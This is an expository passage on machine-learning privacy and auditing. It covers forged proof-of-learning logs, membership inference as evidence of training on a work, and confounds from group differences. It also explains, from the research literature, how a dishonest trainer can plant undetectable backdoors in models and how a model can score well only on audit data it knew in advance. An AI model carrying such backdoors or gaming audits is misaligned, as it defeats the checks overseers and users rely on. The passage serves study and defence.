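Different data can produce the same model, so a model may not reveal which data it was trained on. Suppose the hospital's model is a single number, an estimate of the average blood pressure. At each training step, the program takes a batch of patients and moves the number a tenth of the way towards the batch's average. If the number is 100, a batch with pressures of 120 and 160 moves it to 104, and so does a batch with 130 and 150. Someone who sees every intermediate value still can't tell which two patients the hospital used.

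Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, use this fact against a kind of evidence called proof of learning. The owner logs the model's parameters before and after each training step, along with the batch. A verifier repeats the steps and accepts the log if every result is close to the logged parameters, with a small tolerance for rounding differences between computers. To forge a log, the owner keeps the parameters and replaces each batch that contains a certain record with one that doesn't but has almost the same effect. If a patient asked a hospital to remove their record, the hospital could then produce a plausible log of training without it and never retrain the model.

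Large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If one record's effect has variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality says that the average over b independent records is ε or more away from the population mean with a probability of at most

σ² / (bε²)

If blood pressures have a standard deviation of 20, the average of a batch of 10,000 is within 1 of the mean at least 96% of the time. Two separate batches are both that close at least 92% of the time, so their averages differ by less than 2 at least that often. Thudi and colleagues prove that, however small ε is, an owner who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data can extend almost any dataset into one that a completely different dataset forges. They also tested forging on a small classifier of handwritten digits, by drawing random batches without the record and keeping the one with the closest effect. The error was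 below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ with large batches.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, turned this into a defence against membership claims. They could forge a valid log for at least 98.8% of the training records in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. It didn't work for outliers, because no other records had a similar effect. Membership is therefore hardest to deny for the patients who are most exposed to membership attacks.

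A forged log shows that the model could have come from other data, but not how likely that was. In the earlier example, the hospital's model could produce high confidence with or without the patient's record, but the attacker still had an advantage of 0.3 because high confidence was more likely in one case than in the other. Forgery therefore undermines a claim of certainty about one record, but it doesn't lower an advantage measured over many training runs. Kong and colleagues likewise say that their results don't apply to owners' use of membership attacks to test their own models before release.

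### How far forgery reaches

Later papers dispute whether forged logs would fool a competent verifier. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of records could have produced exactly the same training step. A verifier can check these conditions quickly, and they held at every step the researchers sampled. Baluta, who presented the work, proposed using it in court to settle copyright disputes over training data.

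Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that this result covers only existing forging methods, which take replacements from the rest of the training data. The result also assumes a verifier who accepts no error, which is unrealistic without the original hardware. They therefore measured the error from honestly repeating a training step. For a digit classifier with 61,706 parameters, it was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics card and about 10⁻⁷ on another type.

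Forgeries usually had much larger errors. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision. When the forger replaced a single record, the error ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, depending on the record and the stage of training. The error was sometimes as small as an honest one, but only when the number format was less precise and the forger replaced one record out of 100.

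A verifier who knows the normal error can catch most existing forgeries, but it is hard to decide how much error to allow. In one test with the cards' usual source of randomness switched off, honest results from two types of card differed by about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest owner, and one who allowed much more would make forgery easier.

An exact forgery would pass at any limit. Forging the blood-pressure model exactly is easy because only one average has to match, but a network has thousands of parameters that must all match. Suliman and colleagues prove that for a fully connected network trained on one record at a time, no two different records have the same effect. With larger batches there can be infinitely many exact replacements, but most aren't valid data; they may, for example, contain pixel values that no image file can store. Suliman and colleagues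 suspect, but haven't proved, that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a reason to think that suitable replacements are rare. The share of possible records that would match a given step to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of features in a record and r is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change without much effect on the step. If d − r is 10, a limit ten times as strict makes this bound 100,000 times smaller. A forger who designs records for the purpose can still do better than chance.

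The clearest warning sign is a log that the owner produces only after a complaint, with errors larger than the hardware can explain. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the training procedure, since neither the model nor the log is enough. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known ways of forging, searching through random batches and swapping a record for its closest neighbour in the same class. The problem is still open. *SciCheck* (2026), a paper on checking research models, notes that people can build logs that pass verification with less computation than honest training takes. According to Suliman and colleagues, an attacker who does this needs to know the verifier's limit in advance.

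### Membership as proof that a work was used

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a language model on their book needs to prove membership. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership attacks can't do this. The novelist would have to show that the attack would probably not have flagged the book if the company hadn't used it. Measuring that requires models trained on the same data without the book, but outsiders don't know exactly what the data were, and retraining a large model would cost far too much.

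Testing the attack on other books doesn't reliably show how often it would wrongly flag the disputed novel. Suppose it flags only one in 1,000 books that the company can't have used. If the novel is full of stock phrases, or thousands of websites quote it, a model could predict its text well without having trained on the book itself, and the attack might flag it every time. The one-in-1,000 rate is only an average over other books. Evidence is therefore weak if its false-positive rate comes entirely from other works. The hospital doesn't have this problem because its model is small enough that it can train hundreds of copies without a given patient's data.

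Zhang and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence: canaries, watermarked data and data extraction. With the first two, the author's random choices substitute for the missing model.

To use a canary, the novelist generates 1,000 random strings of characters before publishing, picks one at random and hides it in the online edition. Later they check which of the 1,000 strings the model assigns the highest probability. If the company didn't train the model on that edition, the model's ranking is unrelated to the novelist's choice, so the hidden string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This is the test's false-positive rate, and the novelist can calculate it without training a second model. The other 999 strings have to stay secret until the test.

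A watermark can work in a similar way without odd strings. The novelist finds 20 places where two wordings are equally good and flips a coin to choose which one to publish in each. If the company didn't use the book, the model should favor the published wording in about ten places. The chance that it would do so in at least 16 is only 0.6%, and the chance for all 20 is about one in a million.

In data extraction, the novelist gets the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. If a model that had never seen the passage guessed each next word correctly half the time, it would get 50 in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. This calculation relies on an assumption about how predictable the text is, whereas the other two calculations rely only on the novelist's coin flips or random picks.

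Canaries and watermarks must be added before the company collects the text, so they can't help with a book that is already out. The company might also delete strange-looking strings from its training data. All three methods show only that the model trained on some copy of the text, which may have been someone else's quotation. If 100 novelists each run a canary test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%.

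### When members differ as a group

An attacker can also score well on a membership test by detecting some other difference between members and non-members. In the game by Humphries and colleagues, members come from one hospital and non-members from another, so an attacker can succeed by recognising the hospital. Suppose an attack flags 70% of members, 65% of other patients at the same hospital and 20% of patients at the other hospital. An experiment that compares members with patients at the other hospital would give an advantage of 0.50, but only 0.05 of that comes from membership. The remaining 0.45 comes from the difference between hospitals.

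Salem and colleagues' *SoK* uses the same intermediate group to split the advantage in this game into two parts. The proof first replaces the members with new patients from the same hospital, and detecting that change is ordinary membership inference. The proof then replaces those new patients with patients from the other hospital. Neither of these two replacement groups was in the training set, so the attacker only has to work out whether the patient and the model come from the same hospital, which is property inference.

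An experimenter can avoid mistaking recognition of a group for recognition of a record by including non-members from the same group as the members. Leaving them out is a sign of this mistake, as is any systematic difference between members and non-members in date, place or source. Sometimes no such non-members exist. If a hospital trained its model on all of its HIV patients, it has no others to compare them with. Recognising that someone belongs to the group is then as harmful as recognising their record, because everyone in the group is a member.

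Correlation between records can cause similar confusion. With Laplace noise of scale 1 on the hospital's count, even an attacker who knows everyone else's data has an advantage of at most 0.39 on one patient. But suppose ten members of a family always visit together, and all ten have the same bit. The attacker now has to tell apart two counts that differ by ten, and the advantage is

1 − e^(−10/2)

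or about 0.99. The noise still hides each person's own contribution, since removing one relative changes the count by only one. What the attacker has detected is the family. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the worlds that the grader chose at the start. A hospital that wants to hide whole families has to compare datasets with and without a family and add about ten times as much noise.

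### Differences that no efficient test finds

Suppose a hospital pays a contractor to train its model and wants to know whether the contractor planted a backdoor. The two worlds are an honestly trained model and one with a backdoor. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir studied undetectable backdoors, for which every distinguisher with limited computing power has only a negligible advantage in telling the two apart. In one version the distinguisher can only query the model, and in a stronger one it also has access to the parameters and the training data.

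Głuch and colleagues summarise results showing that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that queries alone cannot detect. For one training method, the backdoor is undetectable even to a distinguisher with full access to the model and its data. Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions. The query-only result is less surprising, since a device with a secret password can also hide its behaviour from anyone who only presses its buttons.

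The contractor, who knows the secret, can get the answer they want by slightly altering a patient's data. With one such query, the contractor can usually tell the two models apart. The same pair of models therefore has a grade near 1 for the contractor and near 0 for everyone else. A strong grade doesn't help here, because it only covers models that differ more than these two, which agree on almost all ordinary patients.

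Unlike the other problems, this one leaves no sign for the person running the test. The theorem means that finding no difference, even after a long search, doesn't prove that there isn't one. It doesn't establish how much computing power would be enough to find a backdoor in one particular model, since a negligible advantage describes what happens as a security parameter grows.

Christiano and others followed this up in 2024 by asking which classes of models a defender can protect. In their version, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs, but the input that triggers the backdoor is picked at random. A defender with unlimited computing power can protect exactly those classes that a program can learn from examples. They also use cryptographic tools to show that no efficient defence exists for one very broad class, all circuits of moderate size.

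Simple classes of models are safer from backdoors. Christiano and others found that a defence exists whenever a class has bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The threshold models have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can answer 1 on a low input and 0 on a higher one. A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Głuch and colleagues mention randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers on many randomly altered copies of an input and may disrupt the trigger.

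In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss study deceptive inputs to models that may have no backdoor. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all attackers with roughly the square root of its computing power, or an attack that fools all defenders with roughly the square root of its computing power, using inputs they can hardly tell from natural ones. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can also extract some kinds of model with queries that no efficient monitor can tell from ordinary ones.

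Some hidden differences are much easier to find. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that was over 99% accurate on audit data its provider knew in advance but under 30% accurate on new data from the same source. An auditor could have discovered this difference by testing the model on new data.

### Advantage and harm

Advantage measures how well an attacker can tell two worlds apart, but not how much the difference matters to anyone.

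| Attack | Grade | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a risk score that the hospital took from a textbook | exact copy | almost none, since anyone can look it up |
| Finding out whether a resident is in a complete national census | advantage of 1 | none, since everyone knows that all residents are in it |
| Finding out whether a neighbour is in an HIV training set | advantage of 0.10 | may reveal a diagnosis |

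Salem and colleagues say that an attack's consequences depend mainly on its goal and on how sensitive the data are. The consequences are the same whether the attacker used queries or read the parameters. An attack that needs parameters may rank lower because it needs more access, but it harms a patient just as much.

Jebreel and colleagues go further and describe a paradox in membership inference. If the training data cover only part of a population, an attacker can't use membership to establish a confidential fact with certainty, because someone outside the training set might match the same description. If the data cover the whole population, membership is already public. They conclude that membership attacks pose little threat in either case.

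This leaves out the harm an uncertain inference can do. Suppose 1,000 of a region's 100,000 people have HIV, and the hospital trained its model on 500 of them. An attacker tests everyone with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an advantage of about 0.10. The attack flags about 150 people, of whom about 50 have HIV. A flagged person's probability of having HIV rises from 1% to 34%. An employer who acted on that would also harm the roughly 100 flagged people who don't have HIV, none of whom were in the training set. Jebreel and colleagues do accept that such inferences can provide leads for further investigation.

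Their argument about the harm defences can do is stronger. Adding noise to protect against a membership attack can make a model less accurate, and they point out that in healthcare even a 1% drop can have serious consequences, especially in diagnosing rare diseases. A hospital that adds noise just because an attack got a high grade could do more harm than the attack. They suggest protecting the sensitive part of the data directly, for example by training on a sample of the patients. In the HIV example, training on all 1,000 patients would raise the probability for a flagged person to about 50%, if the attack's two rates stayed the same. Training on only half of them brings it down to 34%, which still leaves most of the risk.
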